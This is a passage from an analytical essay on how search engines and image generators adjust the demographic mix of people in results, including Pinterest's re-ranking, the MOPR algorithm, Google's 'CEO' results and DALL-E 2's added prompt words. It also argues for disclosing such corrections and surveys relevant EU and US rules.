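Utility is the score the engine first used to rank each picture, θ sets how much that score counts, and S is a table of the similarities between the pictures. For two pictures with similarity s, the determinant det(S) is 1 − s². Suppose s is 0.9 for two pictures in the same skin-tone range and 0.1 for two in different ranges. The logarithms of the determinants are −1.66 and −0.01, so a second picture from a new range has an advantage of 1.65. With θ at 5, the engine chooses it unless its utility is more than 0.165 below that of a picture from the same range as the first. With θ at 20, the margin shrinks to about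 0.04. Finding the best set for a whole page would take too long, so the engine adds one picture at a time.

Pinterest compared the systems in live experiments, with a few million users in each group for Search. The round-robin method raised the diversity measure by 250% in October 2020 and also increased engagement. The switch to the determinantal process in April 2021 improved engagement but changed diversity little. In some other countries, diversity rose by 200% to 400% compared with uncorrected results.

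A separate test on product recommendations shows the trade-off more clearly. Round-robin had raised diversity there by 270% with no clear effect on engagement. Replacing it with the determinantal process in 2022 lowered diversity slightly, but clicks, saves and similar actions rose by more than 5%.

These percentages give only the relative change, not how diverse the results became. A rise of 250% multiplies the starting figure by 3.5, so the share of queries showing every range might have gone from 2% to 7% or from 20% to 70%. The company was also testing its own product, and engagement is an imperfect sign that people found what they wanted. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that changing the mix of people need not drive users away. Beauty and fashion are favourable cases, since someone looking for a lipstick shade has a practical reason to want a particular skin tone, and nobody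 has published a comparable live test for "CEO".

Re-ranking alone was not enough at Pinterest because the engine ranks only a few hundred or a few thousand candidates for each search, retrieved from a collection of billions of items. If none of those candidates shows dark skin, a re-ranker can't add one that does. Silva and colleagues describe three remedies, all limited to pictures already in the collection. The engine can fetch extra candidates until each skin-tone range has enough, keep a separate reserve of the best candidates from each range, or require a minimum share of candidates from a given range. The last of these raised diversity in Search by a further 14% in 2022.

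### What the relevance score leaves out

We can measure how much utility a correction loses only if the utility scores are right. Silva and colleagues note that a utility score may predict whether people will click on, save or buy something, and that ranking models may place some groups too high or too low. If people have clicked on pictures that fit a stereotype, the score will partly measure the stereotype.

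Suppose this effect has lowered the score of every woman in the invented pool by 0.04. Their true scores are then 0.94, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, and the most relevant page has two women instead of one. Going from one woman to two makes the page slightly more relevant, although the engine's scores show a loss. A page with equal numbers of women and men is still less relevant than the best page, but by 0.016 instead of 0.030. An engineer can't detect this effect from the scores alone. People would have to judge the pictures separately, and their judgements may contain the same stereotype.

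The mean also uses a score given to each picture separately, so it doesn't account for repetition. An eighth picture of a man in a suit may score 0.89 but add nothing for a searcher who has already passed over seven like it.

### A dataset as the target

Setting a target by hand is easy for two genders but hard for combinations of gender, race and age. Suppose a page shows ten white women and ten Black men. Half the people are women and half are Black, so the page passes a check on gender or race alone, but it shows no Black women.

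Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, let a reference dataset stand for the target. In its simplest form, their measure is

MPR = the largest value, over all groups, of |share in results − share in reference|

The groups can overlap and can include combinations. If each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the reference, MPR for the page above is 25 percentage points. Their algorithm, MOPR, reduces the gap in steps:

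1. Choose the most relevant pictures without any limits.
2. Find the group whose share is furthest from its share in the reference.
3. If the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance, add a limit for that group.
4. Choose the most relevant pictures that satisfy all the limits so far, and return to step 2.

The search ends when every gap is within the tolerance or the algorithm reaches its maximum number of rounds.

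In one test, Oesterling and colleagues used an artificial reference with equal numbers in every group. They retrieved 50 faces for each of ten occupations from UTKFace, a collection whose race labels are white, Black, Asian, Indian and "others". Ordinary ranking returned 67.8% men and 38.4% white people. MOPR returned exactly 50% men and 20% from each racial category. Combinations of gender and race were less even, with 13.0% Asian men but 7.0% Asian women, because this version of the algorithm set limits only on single attributes. An older approach favours pictures that look different from those already chosen, but pictures can differ in pose and background without differing much in who they show. This approach still returned 64.6% men and raised the white share to 45.0%.

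Full balance soon becomes impossible as more attributes are added. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the measure to image generators, mentions a case in which 27 attributes produce over 7 billion combinations.

The reference also carries its own skew into the results. Oesterling and colleagues call the choice of dataset and attributes "an inherently social and political choice". For most tests they used FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, gender and age, but they did not always use all of it. For "programmer", they took the 10,000 pictures that CLIP scored as most similar to the query. If CLIP associates programmers with men, those 10,000 will include too many men, and the target will reproduce part of the skew it was meant to correct.

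### When "CEO" looks corrected and "CEO United States" does not

The rule for choosing which queries to correct gets the least attention in this research, and it may be the easiest input to get wrong. In the study that produced their re-rankers, Feng and Shah searched Google, Baidu, Yandex and the South Korean engine Naver for ten occupations, with and without "United States" in the query. They took up to 200 results per search and collected more than 18,000 pictures in total.

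On Google, the share of women in results for "CEO" matched workforce statistics, according to the University of Washington. Adding "United States" made the top results almost all men, and adding "UK" made them all men. The pattern was the same on Bing. "CEO" and "chief executive officer" also gave different results, especially with the country added. Adding "United States" changed the results on the other three engines too, though the direction and size of the change varied by occupation.

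Feng and Shah conclude that Google had corrected particular queries after bad publicity instead of fixing the problem systematically, which Shah compared to "whack-a-mole". The pattern fits their conclusion, but Google hasn't explained how its results changed. Another possible explanation is that "CEO" brings up stock photographs of unnamed executives, while "CEO United States" brings up articles about the heads of large companies. Women ran very few of those companies, so a page of almost all men would be close to accurate for that group.

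Either way, correcting only a list of phrases would be a poor rule. Adding a country to "CEO" doesn't specify a gender, so a company that wants a certain gender mix for "CEO" needs a reason not to want it when the query also names a country. The finding also makes it risky to judge an engine by its most famous query.

### Recognising which queries are open

Recent methods try to decide automatically which prompts to correct. *BioPro* (2025), a method for captions and image generation, corrects only prompts that don't state a gender, as SANER does. This test would treat "signers of the Declaration of Independence" as open to correction, because the phrase contains no gendered word.

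*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, published in July 2026, uses similarity scores instead of a word list to decide which queries to correct. The method finds the best match for a query, then compares that image's similarity to the query with its average similarity to a set of demographic descriptions. If the first score exceeds the second by less than 0.02, the method treats the query as sensitive and adjusts the model for that one search, aiming for equal shares. To use invented numbers, it would correct a search for "doctor" if the best match scored 0.28 against the query and 0.27 against the descriptions, but not a search for "bicycle" if the scores were 0.30 and 0.15.

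Accuracy on ImageNet was 70.4% when the method chose which inputs to correct, but 54.0% when it corrected all of them. The method chose to correct 99.9% and 99.8% of the queries in two collections of pictures of people, and 0.1% of those from ImageNet. But these rates only show that it can separate people from objects. The best match for "female doctor" is also a picture of a person, so the method might well correct that query too. The method is also slow, taking 467 milliseconds for a corrected query compared with 4.5 for ordinary CLIP.

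Historical queries require knowledge of the period, which neither approach tests for. An engine that aimed for equal numbers on "German soldiers 1943" would have to promote pictures of nurses, modern re-enactors or film actors, which would be a milder version of Gemini's mistake. Feng and Shah's best algorithm would also go wrong if it applied current workforce figures to "Victorian doctors".

Jung and colleagues propose making the reference depend on the request. Their example is "a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete", for which an image generator should not be penalised for showing only men, because only men played in that tournament. If the year were 2023, the request would refer to the women's World Cup, and the generator should show only women. They suggest that labour statistics could supply the reference for occupations. For a tournament, the reference would have to come from the list of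 players, and for most other queries about the past, no suitable dataset exists. When there is no suitable dataset, a search engine could leave the ranking unchanged, since a target based on a different group of people is likely to make the results less accurate.

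## What a search engine should disclose about its corrections

Someone who sees six women among the first 20 pictures for "CEO" can't tell whether the company re-ranked the results to reach that number or whether they would have included six women anyway. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs a picture for a slide, but it matters to anyone who takes the page as evidence about chief executives.

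Many people trust what search engines show them. In a 2012 Pew survey, 66% of users called search engines "a fair and unbiased source of information" (cited in Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*).

### How a hidden correction changes the evidence

Suppose a searcher thinks it equally likely that women hold 10% or 30% of chief executive jobs, and then sees a page with six women in 20 pictures. If the engine had picked executives at random, the chance of exactly six women at the 30% figure would be

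C(20, 6) × 0.3⁶ × 0.7¹⁴ ≈ 0.19

where C(20, 6) is the number of ways to choose six places out of 20. At the 10% figure the chance is about 0.009. The page is about 22 times as likely under the higher figure, so the searcher should now be about 96% sure of it.

Now suppose the company shows six women whatever the true figure is. The page would look the same either way, so the searcher learns nothing from it and should still be 50% sure. A searcher who doesn't know this will still become 96% sure. To read the page correctly, they need to know that the company changed the mix and what target it used.

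This argument for disclosure doesn't depend on which target is fair. A page with equal numbers misleads people who take it for a sample of the workforce, and people can use a page that does match the workforce as evidence only if they know it matches. A company whose owners removed female executives from its results because they wanted women at home would probably be reluctant to disclose this, but it would owe its users the same information.

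The argument also applies to pages the company doesn't correct, because their pictures aren't a random sample of the country's executives either. In 2018, someone who treated the uncorrected page for "chief executive" as a sample of the workforce would have badly underestimated women's share.

A company can't announce every change it makes to its rankings. Google made more than 4,800 improvements to search in 2020, according to a Bloomberg story in TechCentral. Most changes, such as those that remove spam, need no notice, but changes to who appears in pictures do, because people draw conclusions about the world from those pictures and can't see who is missing. Castillo's *Fairness and Transparency in Ranking* quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's point that television viewers can notice when the evening news ignores a protest, but algorithmic filtering gives them no such sign.

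### From a published policy to outside audits

The easiest form of disclosure is a published policy. In 2021 Google began to show a wider range of skin tones for searches such as "woman", "happy family" and "professional hairstyles". It had planned to present the change at an event that September but dropped it from the agenda, then confirmed it to the press in October. In a later blog post, Google said it was rolling out "a greater range of skin tones" for broad searches about people. Readers of that post could learn that Google corrects some results and roughly which ones, but not how wide a range it aims for or whether a particular search counts as broad.

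A notice on the results page reaches people who would never read a company blog. This invented one for "CEO" uses the 2018 figures:

> **We adjusted the mix of people on this page.** Women hold 28% of chief executive jobs in the United States, and we aim to show about that share. Six of these 20 pictures show women. Without the adjustment, two would. Software estimates gender from the pictures and makes mistakes. *See the page without this adjustment. Read our policy.*

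A reader of this notice learns that the company intervened, by how much, and which baseline it used. The notice also gives the workforce figure, so the reader can avoid misreading the unadjusted page. The reader can't learn why the company chose the workforce over equal shares as its baseline, which pictures it moved, whether the query "CEO United States" gets the same treatment, or whether anything in the notice is true.

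If the search engine aimed for equal shares of women and men, it would also have to explain in the notice that showing ten women in 20 pictures doesn't mean women make up half the people in the job. For an uncorrected page, one sentence might be enough: "These pictures reflect what websites publish and how we rank it, not who does this job."

Castillo describes a related proposal, a "nutritional label" for rankings that could show a ranking's ingredients, its diversity and whether it passes certain fairness tests. The label would also have to name the baseline, or its scores would mean little.

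The link to the unadjusted page adds a further level of disclosure by letting people compare the two versions. Google already offers something similar for spelling, when it shows results for a corrected word and a link to results for the word as typed. A company that re-ranks its results can easily provide such a link by skipping that step. If it has rebalanced its training data instead, an uncorrected version exists only if it keeps an old model running. The company should avoid labelling the unadjusted version "neutral" or "original", which would suggest that nobody had made any choices about it.

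A public log would record each correction, with its date, the queries it covers, the target, the source of the target and the measured effect. Another Google feature shows why such a log is needed. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries in each of three rounds to study the banners that Google places above poor results. Banners warning of possibly unreliable results appeared for about 0.02% of queries in October 2023 and for none in September 2024, though many of the queries that had triggered them still led to low-quality sites. Robertson and colleagues inferred that Google might have dropped the banners in August 2024, a few months before a US presidential election, but they had no public log in which to check.

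Outside auditors could check whether a company's statements are true. Researchers can already count the people on a results page without anyone's permission. Rohrbach et al. (2026), for example, audited Google image results for political queries in many countries and found that women made up well below half of the people shown. But unless the company gives them access, researchers can't compare a page with the pool of images it came from, or with the page the engine would have shown without a correction.

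### Google's notes on "Jew" and Michelle Obama

In the spring of 2004, the top Google result for "Jew" was Jew Watch, an antisemitic site. Campaigners petitioned Google to remove it and asked people to link the word to a Wikipedia article instead. Google refused to remove the site, but placed a box above the results with the title "Offensive Search Results" and the words "We're disturbed about these results as well." The box linked to an explanation, and one reason Google gave there was that the word "Jew" on its own often appears in antisemitic writing. Like Google's later explanation for "white couples", this was a claim about how people label things.

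Grimmelmann notes in *The Google Dilemma* (2009) that Google could have removed the site without a trace. Google instead kept the result and explained it, an early example of disclosure about an uncorrected page.

Google's statements about its own powers were less reliable. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004) quotes a Google representative as saying in April 2004, "We're not able to make any manual changes to the results". Yet Google had recently won a lawsuit over such a change. Search King, an Oklahoma web company, had sued after its score on Google's ten-point scale of importance fell from 8 to 4 overnight. In Grimmelmann's paraphrase, Google replied that if it had adjusted the score by hand, it had a good reason. The court held that the First Amendment protected Google's choice.

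JTA reported that within weeks Jew Watch stopped appearing in results for "Jew", though it still came up, with a disclaimer, in searches for its own name. Grimmelmann attributes the change to the linking campaign, but a searcher could not have confirmed that from the results page.

In November 2009 the top image result for "Michelle Obama" was a picture altered to make her look like an ape. Google bought an advertisement on its own results page that read "Sometimes our search results can be offensive. We agree", according to the Associated Press's *Google apologizes for offensive first lady image* (2009). The advertisement linked to a letter in which Google apologised and said that it doesn't remove pages just because people complain. The letter, quoted in The Independent's *Google explains racist, anti-Semitic search results* (2009), also said that the "beliefs and preferences" of Google's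 staff do not "determine or impact" the results. Grimmelmann had already objected to that sentence when Google used it about its results for "Jew", because staff constantly adjust the ranking towards results they expect users to find useful.

The notice was also unreliable in practice. Reporters at The Next Web found that it didn't appear every time the picture did.

It also did not tell people what had happened to earlier copies. According to a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, Google had removed one from its results because the site hosting it was linked to malware. When another copy disappeared from a blog, a Google spokesperson told eWeek, "We did not pull the image", and said that the people who posted it had apparently taken it down. Both accounts can be true, because they concern different copies, but a searcher who saw the picture disappear, return and disappear again could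 easily have suspected the company of lying. A log of removals with reasons would have cleared this up.

### Google's unexplained change to "CEO"

Google published no comparable note about "CEO". Fast Company's *Why is it still so hard to find women CEOs on Google Images?* (2018) reports that a 2018 count found women made up 11% of the people in the results, and that Google gave no on-the-record statement when a reporter asked about it. By the time Feng and Shah ran their audit, women's share of the results for "CEO" matched the workforce, but the skew toward men returned when "United States" was added to the query.

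The published accounts of what happened in between conflict. Feng and Shah write that Google acted quickly after Kay and colleagues' study drew attention in 2015, but three years later women's share was still only 10% or 11%. The University of Washington says that Google "has claimed to have fixed this issue", without quoting the claim or giving its date. Google may have corrected the query on purpose, news sites may have published more pictures of female executives, or a general change to the ranking may have raised women's share by accident. The results were open to odd influences, since Fast Company's reporter found the actress Gal Gadot among the CEOs.

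If Google set the share to match the workforce, the results page is a rough guide to the workforce, but if a burst of news stories produced the share, the match is a coincidence and may not last.

### The words OpenAI added to prompts

OpenAI was much more open about DALL-E 2, its image generator, but left out the important detail that it was adding words to users' prompts. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The company said it applied the technique when a prompt, such as one for a "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. Users could therefore learn that a correction existed, when it applied and roughly what its target was.

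On the day of the announcement, Andy Baio asked DALL-E 2 for "a sign that spells", without saying what it should spell. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that he got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". OpenAI had added these words to the end of the prompt, and the model rendered them as the sign's text. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a stick figure in front of a sign and got a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

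New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reports that a spokesperson confirmed OpenAI modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to let the magazine run its own tests.

Showing the altered prompt would have taken almost no effort. With a line under the picture such as "We added: Black, male", Zhang would have known why the caption was there and could have asked for a picture without it. The line would also have made the target easier to understand. Weights based on the world's population would make about half of the firefighters women, which is very different from the workforce, but a user could read "more accurately reflect" as a promise to show firefighters as they are.

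OpenAI's evidence that the technique worked was also hard to interpret. The company reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. If that is a ratio of two percentages, the earlier one was at most 8.3%, because 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%. But the later one could have been 12% or 90%.

### Do notices change how people read results?

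Epstein and colleagues tested notices about biased rankings in experiments with 3,600 people from 39 countries. Participants read short biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine. It gave everyone access to the same 30 web pages, but listed pages favouring Cameron first for some people and pages favouring Miliband first for others.

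| What participants saw | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate |
|---|---|
| No alert | 39.0% |
| A banner naming the candidate whom the ranking favoured | 22.1% |
| The banner, plus a mark beside each result showing whom it favoured | 13.8% |

The more detailed alert removed about two thirds of the effect. People who saw alerts also spent more time on lower-ranked results. Without an alert, participants who noticed the bias were influenced more than those who didn't, so a company can't assume that observant users will correct for a skew. Only a ranking that alternated between the candidates removed the effect entirely. If the same holds for pictures, a notice on a skewed page would reduce false impressions less than correcting the page.

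Detail also seemed to matter in a study by Ludolph and others, described by Epstein and colleagues, that added warnings to search results about vaccination. A general warning about misleading information did little unless it came with clear facts. This favours a notice that gives the actual share of women among chief executives over one that says only "results may not be representative".

In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), researchers labelled each search result with its position on a debated topic. The labels led people to click on a wider range of views, especially when the results were biased, but this effect appeared only in a later analysis that excluded some participants.

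All of these experiments used text about politics, health or other disputed topics, usually with a warning about bias. None tested a notice that a company had deliberately changed the mix of people in a set of pictures.

### Objections to a notice

Participants in an experiment are told to look for information, whereas most people searching for a picture will probably never glance at a notice, especially if notices appear everywhere. But open-ended queries for pictures of people are a small part of image search, so notices limited to them would be fairly rare. A notice can also be useful even if only one reader in a thousand is a teacher or journalist who passes the information on. Companies can make notices easy to miss, though. Castillo recalls that early search engines called paid listings "premium results" or "featured listings", until consumer groups complained and the US Federal Trade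 Commission warned the companies in 2002.

Publishing a target could also help people manipulate the results. If a stock agency knows that a search company wants to show more female executives, it may attach "CEO" to any picture of a woman in a suit. People have manipulated Google with much less information. In 2001 a student got a friend's page to the top of the results for "talentless hack" by asking people to link to it with those words. This risk is a good reason to keep quiet about how the software recognises a suitable picture, but not to hide the target, which the agency could discover by looking at the results.

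Backlash is a more serious problem for companies. "We adjusted the number of women" is easy to mock, and the White House has already cited generated pictures in its order on AI neutrality. But secrecy doesn't reliably prevent backlash. Users exposed the words OpenAI was adding to prompts within a day, and the leaked Google document about CEOs caused trouble for Google over a correction it may not have made at the time.

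A notice that women are rare in plumbing shouldn't stop balanced results from showing a girl that women can do the job, because the women in the photographs are still plumbers. A supporter of balanced results might object that if a page with ten female plumbers is supposed to change what people believe about the trade, the notice will cancel much of the effect. But then the correction works only by giving people a false belief about how common female plumbers are, which is an argument against the correction.

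Finally, a notice may make a poor target seem authoritative. "We aim for 28%" sounds scientific, but the figure depends on someone's choice of which executives to count. Searchers may also assume that a page without a notice is neutral. Robertson and colleagues cite evidence that warnings about sources of unknown reputation may slightly reduce trust in accurate sources. Naming the source of the figure helps with the first problem. A short notice on uncorrected pages helps with the second, but it adds to the number of notices people may ignore.

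### What EU law requires

Three EU laws reach search engines, but none of them clearly requires a notice like the one for "CEO".

The platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since July 2020, comes closest to requiring a published policy. Under Article 5, a search engine must provide an up-to-date description, in plain language, of the main parameters that determine its ranking and their relative importance. It doesn't have to reveal its algorithms, or details that would let people manipulate results in ways that harm consumers. A demographic target could count as a main parameter, but a company could argue that it affects too few searches to qualify. The regulation is meant to protect businesses that depend on search traffic rather than people who look at the pictures. The European Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025, but the duty remains in force until a repeal takes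 effect.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, does more for outside auditors. Its strictest rules cover search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission put Google Search and Bing in that category in April 2023. Every year, both must assess the risks their services pose, including risks to non-discrimination. They must also take steps to reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and publish reports. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study these risks. In principle, a researcher could ask how often Google changes the mix of people in image results and what target it aims for.

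The Act also requires very large search engines that use recommender systems to offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. Turning off profiling would remove the effect of a user's own history but leave in place a correction that everyone gets for "CEO", so this version is not the same as a link to uncorrected results.

The AI Act doesn't set rules for the order of pictures found on the web, but its transparency rules cover generated pictures. Since August 2026, companies that release new image generators have had to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect, though the Commission had proposed a later deadline for generators already on the market. A searcher who asks Google for a picture of "a couple" could therefore find out that a model made the picture, but not whether anyone had set a target for the couple's race.

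## Who should decide what counts as fair

EU law can help people find out what target a search company uses, but it doesn't specify who should choose that target. The company has a claim to choose, and so do its users, the people in the pictures, and the public, acting through law. Alternatively, nobody might choose for everyone, because people can switch between search engines with different standards.

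### The company and its default

When someone types "nurse", the search company has to show some set of pictures. Nobody else can set a default for every query, and the company has a reason to do it carefully, since people who keep getting useless pictures may leave. It also has records that outsiders lack, such as which searches people repeat with an extra word.

But those records miss some of the harm. A girl who sees 20 male plumbers and decides that the trade isn't for her has no reason to write to Google about it. If she clicked on a picture for her homework, the company will count the search as a success.

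Companies also build guesses about their users into their default search results. *Demystifying Core Ranking in Pinterest Image Search* (2018) describes ranking signals that Pinterest calculated separately by country and gender. Most of Pinterest's users were women, so the company used gender to show men more pictures that were gender-neutral or aimed at men. For skin tone, Pinterest labels the pictures but not the users. Both policies are defensible, but Pinterest's users did not choose either one.

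The default results affect what users click, which weakens the argument a company could make that users already choose by clicking. Silva and colleagues suggest that people's responses to a more diverse page could provide better data for retraining Pinterest's models.

Image search still needs a default, but for these reasons the company shouldn't choose it alone. The obvious people to share the decision with are its users.

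### A tool that asks the user for a target

Searchers know what they need a picture for, and the company usually doesn't. In April 2026 Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, presented a tool for image generators that lets the user say what mix of people to aim for. For the prompt "a doctor", it works as follows:

1. The user declares a target. It can be equal shares, statistics for the United States or the world, or a distribution of the user's own.
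2. If the user wants statistics, a language model (GPT-4o in the tests) supplies the figures with sources and a confidence score. For a prompt with no meaningful statistics, such as "a happy person", it should report zero confidence. The tool then aims for equal shares of six skin types, unless the user has set a different fallback.
3. The language model rewrites the prompt once for each group, as in "a doctor who is Asian".
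4. The image generator makes pictures from each new prompt in proportion to the target. In one example the figures for doctors are 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. A set of 20 pictures would use those prompts 11, 4, 1 and 4 times.
5. Software estimates the skin tone of each face, so that anyone can compare the results with the target.

The comparison uses this formula:

alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

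Here pᵢ is a group's share of the pictures and qᵢ is its share of the target. Suppose the target is a third each of light, medium and dark skin, and the pictures are 70% light, 20% medium and 10% dark. The error is 0.134 + 0.018 + 0.054, or about 0.21, where 0 is a perfect match.

Nizam and Davis tried the tool on 30 occupations, including "nurse", and on six other descriptions such as "a friendly person". Their main tests used Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion, to generate 50 pictures per prompt for each setting. Without the tool, 69% of the people pictured in high-status jobs had the second-lightest of the six skin types, and under 2% had either of the two darkest. In low-status jobs, over 48% had one of the two darkest. When the target was equal shares, the second-lightest type fell to 27% of the pictures for high-status jobs, and the two darkest rose to 30%.

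| Image generator | Average error without the tool | With a target of equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

These are large improvements, although some of the published figures are inconsistent. For high-status jobs in Realistic Vision, the reported error without the tool is 0.179, but the skin types reported for those pictures imply an error of at least 0.227.

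A bigger problem is that the tool sets targets for jobs by race but measures the results by skin tone. Equal numbers of white, Black and Asian doctors won't necessarily have equal numbers of light, medium and dark faces, so the errors in the table are measured against a target slightly different from the one the user declared. Nizam and Davis also didn't report results for plain workforce figures. The nearest setting, halfway between the language model's figures and equal shares, produced 48% light, 26% medium and 26% dark faces for high-status jobs.

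They also set every target themselves and leave for later work how ordinary people would use such a tool. The experiment therefore shows that a generator can follow a declared target, but not whether people would declare sensible ones.

Some people would declare targets that others find offensive. To test how far the tool could go, Nizam and Davis asked for pictures of people in high-status jobs to be 80% Black, and 43 of the 50 pictures showed the darkest skin type. Someone could just as easily ask for no Black people at all, and Nizam and Davis accept that users could enforce "exclusionary preferences". I don't think this matters much for a private search, because anyone can already type "white doctor". It matters more when someone sets the target for others, as a school or a picture agency might.

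Even here, the designers made some of the choices. For "a person suspected of a crime", the tool could have used arrest records as its target. Nizam and Davis ruled those out because they partly reflect how the police work, and used equal shares of the six skin types instead.

### From making pictures to finding them

A search engine could adopt the declared target, the record of where that target came from and the error formula with little change. Prompt rewriting is harder to transfer, because a generator asked for "a nurse who is white" makes a new picture, while a search engine has to find an existing one, and few captions say that a nurse is white. The search could go wrong in the same way as a search for "white couple".

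Image generators have a version of this problem too. When Nizam and Davis tested EntiGen, an earlier method that adds demographic words to prompts, 93% of the people shown in low-status jobs had dark skin. They attribute this to captions seldom mentioning light skin, so asking for it has little effect, while asking for dark skin has a strong one. Their own tool limits the skew by fixing how many pictures each prompt contributes. That wouldn't help a search engine whose query for white nurses found the wrong people.

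The engine would therefore need demographic labels for its pictures, as it does for re-ranking. The language model also adds 300 to 500 milliseconds for each new prompt, which is short compared with the time it takes to generate a picture but noticeable in a search. An engine could avoid most of this delay by storing targets for common queries and offering a short menu above the results, such as "match the workforce", "equal shares" and "no adjustment".

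### Skin-tone filters

Pinterest has offered a simpler control since 2018. According to its *Introducing more inclusive beauty searches*, nearly 60% of the top 100 skin-related search terms in the previous year involved a tone, such as "olive skin". The company concluded that people shouldn't have to add keywords to find ideas that suit them. In a beauty search, users can pick one of four skin-tone palettes and see only matching pictures. Pinterest also lets people narrow hair searches by six hair patterns, and Google has added a skin-tone filter to makeup searches.

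The filter relies on the pictures themselves, so it works even when a caption doesn't mention skin tone. It could therefore help with the kind of failure that affects "white couple", though skin tone isn't the same as race. Pinterest still chooses the mix on an unfiltered page. Inquirer Technology's *Pinterest announces updated inclusive beauty search feature* reports that the site doesn't save a user's selection, for privacy reasons, so anyone who wants the same palette later has to pick it again.

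The published figures on use are hard to interpret. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Pinterest expands its skin tone range tool to more countries* reports a fivefold rise in use in a year but doesn't give the starting level. Pinterest (2024) says that people who used its body-type filter had 66% higher engagement per session than people who didn't, but keen users are probably more likely to try a filter.

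Typed searches give a better idea of how often people specify who they want to see. Among the queries that Gleason and colleagues checked by hand, 306 contained a demographic word and 1,481 were open-ended queries about people, even though adding a word takes only a second. Black participants added "Black" far more often than others did, so the burden of changing the default is unequal. If people use a menu of targets as rarely as they add demographic words, most will see whatever the company has chosen.

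Users who do choose may confirm what they already believe. A person who thinks of nursing as women's work could ask for a page of women and never see a male nurse. It is reasonable to allow this for an adult who wants a particular picture, but the choice is less useful to a child who has just learned the word "nurse", because choosing a good target requires the knowledge the child is searching for.

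### What a vote among viewers would miss

A company could instead ask a sample of viewers which pages seem biased and follow the majority. Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018) give a reason for caution in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*. They showed 281 people in Britain, the United States and India grids of nine pictures from Google and asked what words best described each grid. They revealed the search terms only afterwards, then asked how objective the results were on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants also filled in a 22-item questionnaire about sexism.

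The questionnaire separates hostile sexism, which is antipathy towards women, from benevolent sexism, a positive but traditional view of them. The results for "smart person" showed mostly men, and those for "warm person" mostly women. People who scored higher for benevolent sexism were less likely to rate either set of results as lacking objectivity, even after the researchers controlled for country, age, gender and experience. Each extra point on the scale was associated with 54% lower odds of giving that rating for "smart person" and 40% lower odds for "warm person".

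Sexism made no detectable difference to the ratings for "aggressive person", which returned mostly men, or "anxious person", which returned mostly women. Hostile sexism didn't predict the ratings for any query. The paper's general conclusion, that sexist people are less likely to recognise gender bias, is therefore broader than its results.

Only 70 of 280 people questioned the objectivity of the mostly male "smart person" page, and some of those ratings were probably noise, since 28 people also questioned a page of hot air balloons. If the ratings had been votes on whether to change the page, a majority would have left it alone. But participants were rating objectivity, and someone can think a page is objective and still prefer a different one. Pinterest says its own research shows that users want diverse content, though a company promoting its filters is not the best source for that.

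### The people in the pictures

A searcher who gets poor results loses a few seconds, but the Black teenagers whom Google represented with mugshots had more at stake, even if they never used the search engine. Members of the group pictured may also recognise an insult that most viewers would miss, which is a good reason to ask them before settling on a correction.

In Pinterest's announcement of its skin-tone filter, Alejandra Ramos, who describes herself as a Latina woman of colour, says the filter helps her find ideas that feel "relevant and accessible to me". This is weak evidence that Pinterest consulted people like her, because the company picked the comments for publicity and Ramos was speaking as a searcher about a feature that already existed. A company would learn more by showing people from a group actual pages of results, asking what was wrong with the results, and leaving open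 whether the answer was a filter, a new default or different photographs.

It is hard to decide who speaks for a group. On a results page for "nurse", some male nurses may want more pictures of men, to encourage recruits. Others may care only that the pictures show competent people at work. A nurses' union might have no view on gender but want the company to remove pictures of women in fancy-dress uniforms. If every group could insist on a share of the page, the shares might easily add up to more than the 20 pictures it holds.

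These disagreements are less damaging if the company asks people about how it portrays them without asking them to set percentages. Nurses know better than a search engineer whether a photograph makes their work look ridiculous, but they have no special knowledge of whether a page of results should match the workforce or the population.

### The US government's demand for neutrality

The best reason for setting the standard of fairness by law is that voters can remove a government but not the people who design a search engine. The objection is that a government can impose its own idea of fairness on everyone at once, and a recent American attempt to require neutrality shows how hard that is to avoid.

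President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

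The order covers only what agencies buy, and says that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) extends the rules a little, telling agencies to apply them "where practicable" when they request documents about image generators. An agency that bought a search product containing a language model would have to request information about that model. Neither document covers how a public website ranks existing photographs, though a company that sells a model to the government might use the same model for everyone.

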